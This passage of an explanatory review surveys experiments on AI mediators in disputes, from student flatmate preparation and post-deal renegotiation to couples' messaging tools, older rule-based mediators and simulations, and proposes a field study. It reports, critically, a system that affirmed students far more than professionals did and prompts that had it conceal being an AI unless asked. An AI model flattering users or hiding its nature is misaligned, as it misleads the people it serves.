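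This fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people became less willing to make amends after an AI system endorsed their behavior. But the AI and the professionals differed in many ways besides how often they affirmed people, so the experiment comparing them can't show that affirmation caused the difference. Holding firm also isn't always a mistake, since a student who realizes how much she needs to sleep before an exam has learned something useful.

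Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if a flatmate saw things completely differently. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human rate. In the first experiment, the checking model had rejected only 2.6% of messages, because each message was harmless by itself and the problem was how many there were. With stricter rules, it rejected 22.2%.

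The new prompts clearly changed what the system wrote, but it is less clear that they improved the preparation, because the reported results for the second group don't include how important the issues seemed afterwards. Students in that group became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator did not rise significantly. No one in either experiment went on to negotiate, and the flatmates were fictional.

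A mediator would also be troubled that the prompts instructed the system to introduce itself as the student's mediator without mentioning that it was an AI, and to admit this only if the student asked.

### Improving a deal after people have made it

An AI intermediary can also help after two people have reached an agreement. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. A geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake, and a small business wanted it. In half of the experiment, any deal was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately and proposed new terms, which replaced the original ones only if both people accepted.

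The economist Howard Raiffa suggested this procedure in 1985, and it addresses one reason why people keep secrets. A buyer who needs the domain by Friday won't say so while they are still negotiating the price, because the seller could charge more. Once they have agreed on the price, she can safely tell the seller, who may also want a quick sale.

Participants adopted the AI's proposals 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that people seldom thought of on their own. People who had the AI's help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the agreement fairer. Earlier software did much worse. In a study of one such system, cited by Yang and Nyarko, only 21 of the 163 pairs who could have improved their deal did so. Users of these older tools generally had to reopen the negotiation themselves,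 while users of the AI only had to answer questions and accept or refuse its proposal.

People sometimes accept proposals that merely sound good, so acceptance doesn't prove that a proposal made both people better off, though Yang and Nyarko assume it does. Their experiment also involved a sale between strangers with no grievance, and someone who feels cheated may refuse to reopen an agreement. Still, the method would suit Ana and Ben better than most, because it protects their secrets while they bargain. After they had agreed on the money, the AI could ask each of them privately what else would help, and might learn about the desk.

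### Couples in simulated and real conflicts

Chan and colleagues studied real couples, who have more at stake than people who are role-playing. Their tool, SpeakSoftly, checks each message before it goes out. If it finds an insult, a command or an accusation, it holds the message and shows a warning only to the writer, who can then revise the message or send it unchanged.

Chan and colleagues compared three versions of an AI mediator with an ordinary chat. The basic version only reported that it had detected verbal aggression. The neutral version also suggested better wording and, on request, analyzed both partners' feelings and needs. The empathetic version did the same in a warmer tone and rewarded revisions with points and a thumbs-up.

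In the first phase, couples had 16-minute discussions about subjects they really disagreed on. The researchers call these conflicts simulated because they chose subjects that were not too painful. Eighteen couples stayed in the study, and the analysis covers 31 people. The table shows the median of the participants' own ratings on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | No help | Basic | Neutral | Empathetic |
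|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well they communicated | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| Insight into their own and their partner's feelings | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00 |
| Effect on the relationship | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.67 |

The empathetic version scored significantly higher than no help on all three measures, and the neutral version scored significantly higher on communication and the relationship. The basic warning made no significant difference on any measure. Apparently a pause alone isn't enough, and people also need some idea of what to write instead.

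All these figures are self-ratings. Chan and colleagues conclude that the tool reduced verbal aggression, but they measured this by asking participants rather than by counting insults in the messages. People may also give better ratings to a friendly program that awards them points.

Seven of the couples then used SpeakSoftly for four weeks, whenever they had a real conflict they were willing to share. The group was too small for reliable statistics, so the findings from this phase come only from interviews. Several people found the neutral version more practical in real arguments, although it hadn't been the favorite in the calm experiment. Its advice was shorter, and they had little patience for warmth when they were furious. The couples could deal with their most sensitive quarrels elsewhere, so this phase may not have included their worst conflicts.

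Another tool is used after the argument is over. In *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), ten couples returned to a real quarrel they had had by text more than a week earlier. An AI system replayed it as a small cartoon and guessed what each person had been thinking. Each partner privately corrected the guesses about themselves and then those about the other person, and the couple then watched the result together.

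Some couples found misunderstandings. One woman had taken "let's cool down for a bit" to mean the start of a long silence, but her partner had only wanted a short break. Another couple found an unresolved misunderstanding in a conflict they thought they had settled ten days before. But one participant thought the AI's version made the quarrel sound harsher than it had been.

Participants' confidence that they understood their partner rose from 4.17 to 5.33 on a seven-point scale, and their concern for the partner also rose. Their ratings of how well they took the other's perspective rose less clearly (p = .056). The questionnaires didn't test whether their understanding was accurate, and the paper cites research in which imagining another person's view made people more confident but not more accurate. Participants accepted 69% of the AI's guesses about their partner unchanged, which may mean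 that the guesses were good or that people deferred to them. The study had only one session and no comparison group, so the couples might have done as well by rereading their messages together.

Couples seem to want this limited kind of help. In *Supporting Couples' Social Well-being in Daily Life*, Naito, Bickmore and colleagues (2026) interviewed five couples. They generally preferred subtle mediation to AI-written advice, though they had no finished system to try.

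### Earlier automated mediators

Researchers tested automated mediators before today's chatbots existed. *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 48 pairs of students at the University of Haifa, with one Jewish and one Arab Israeli in each pair, made a comic strip together about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The partners worked in separate rooms and chose from 157 ready-made phrases, which the software showed to each in their own language.

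The automated mediator followed fixed rules. Experts had marked each phrase as escalating, calming or neutral for each side. If a story stayed too bland, the mediator asked the students to express their own points of view, and once they had expressed the conflict, it asked them to look for a resolution. It also prompted whoever was contributing too little. The aim was to let people disagree before they reconciled, which a tool that only softens messages would prevent.

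Half of the pairs had this program as their mediator and half had a trained human mediator. Anger towards the other group fell by similar amounts, from 3.38 to 2.40 with the program and from 3.04 to 2.18 with the human. Willingness to compromise did not change significantly with either mediator. Students trusted the program less, rating it 4.44 out of 6 compared with 5.15 for the human. But 36 of the 48 students who had the program thought it was a person, so prejudice against machines can't easily explain the gap in trust. Perhaps the program's stock questions fitted the conversation less well.

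The experiment is an early sign that software can keep a difficult conversation going. Every pair had a mediator, because pairs without one had failed to finish a story in pilot tests, so some of the drop in anger may have come from the shared task rather than the mediator. The pairs were also only making a comic strip, which did not commit them to anything.

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with people at writing a mediator's next message. It used 50 invented disputes, each only four messages long, over matters such as noise, parcels and a photograph on social media. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each message rated GPT-4o's as better than or equal to the human ones in 84% of disputes, and as better in 60%. They were more divided over the choice of approach, such as whether to calm people down or ask for information. They preferred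 GPT-4o's choice in 22 disputes and the human one in 19, and rated the two equal in 9.

The humans were co-authors of the paper, and neither they nor the evaluators had any experience of mediation. Some of the humans' messages broke a mediator's basic rules. In the dispute over the photograph, one human told a party that keeping the picture online was illegal and that he had to delete it. GPT-4o suggested that the two parties find a picture they both liked. That is more tactful, though it might sidestep a reasonable demand to take the picture down. The experiment is fair evidence that GPT-4o could write a suitable message at one point in a dispute. No real party read the messages, so the experiment can't show whether they would have helped.

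### Group statements and simulated people

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, is better known than these systems. It collects the private opinions of people who disagree about a social or political question, drafts several group statements, and predicts which one each member would prefer. Participants liked its statements better than a human mediator's, and the groups moved closer to agreement. But a person can endorse a statement about public policy without paying anyone, admitting anything or seeing the others again. A statement can also succeed even if one member of a large group objects, while a settlement between Ana and Ben needs both to agree. They also disagree about who burnt a worktop, which better wording can't settle. The system's success suggests that AI could help people word a settlement once they agree on its substance,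 but it is weak evidence that AI could help them reach that agreement.

Other researchers have replaced the disputants with AI models. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 330 Chinese civil disputes to generate more than 14,000 mediations between artificial parties, some competitive and some accommodating. Models also judged how satisfied the parties were and how likely they were to end up in court. Law experts who compared 20 of the simulated processes with human ones mostly saw little difference. Simulations like this can cheaply reveal obvious faults in an AI mediator before any person is at risk. They can't show that real people would accept the terms, keep to them or feel fairly treated, because the artificial parties have nothing at stake.

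In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) had 12 models write interventions for hostile Reddit arguments and another model grade them. The models' average scores all fell between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10, so the test barely separated small models from the best then available. In simulated replies to the interventions, toxic language declined, but argumentativeness changed only slightly. The simulation also showed different trends from the main test, so there is good reason not to rely on either to choose a mediator for real people.

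### No field study yet

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have assigned people with real disputes to an AI mediator and followed them to see whether their agreements lasted. The table shows how close the experiments with human participants came.

| Experiment | The participants' own dispute | People on both sides | Comparison with trained mediators | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
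| Hale and Gratch | No | No | No | None |
| Bergen and Kraus | No | No | Yes | None |
| Yang and Nyarko | No | Yes | No | None |
| Chan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Four weeks of use, seven couples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | No, a shared story | Yes | Yes | None |

A field study would be feasible. Staff at a community mediation service with a waiting list could screen everyone for abuse, then randomly offer people with small disputes either an AI or a human mediator. Six months later, researchers would ask whether agreed payments had arrived, whether anyone had gone to court and whether the people were still speaking to each other.

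Researchers should count lasting agreements as a share of all the disputes they assigned, not just those that settled. Otherwise an AI mediator that gave up on every hard case would appear very successful. If 35% of disputes ended in a lasting agreement with one kind of mediator and 45% with the other, the study would need about 370 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers who waited several months would also catch cases like Ana's, in which someone signs gladly and then doesn't pay the last £150.
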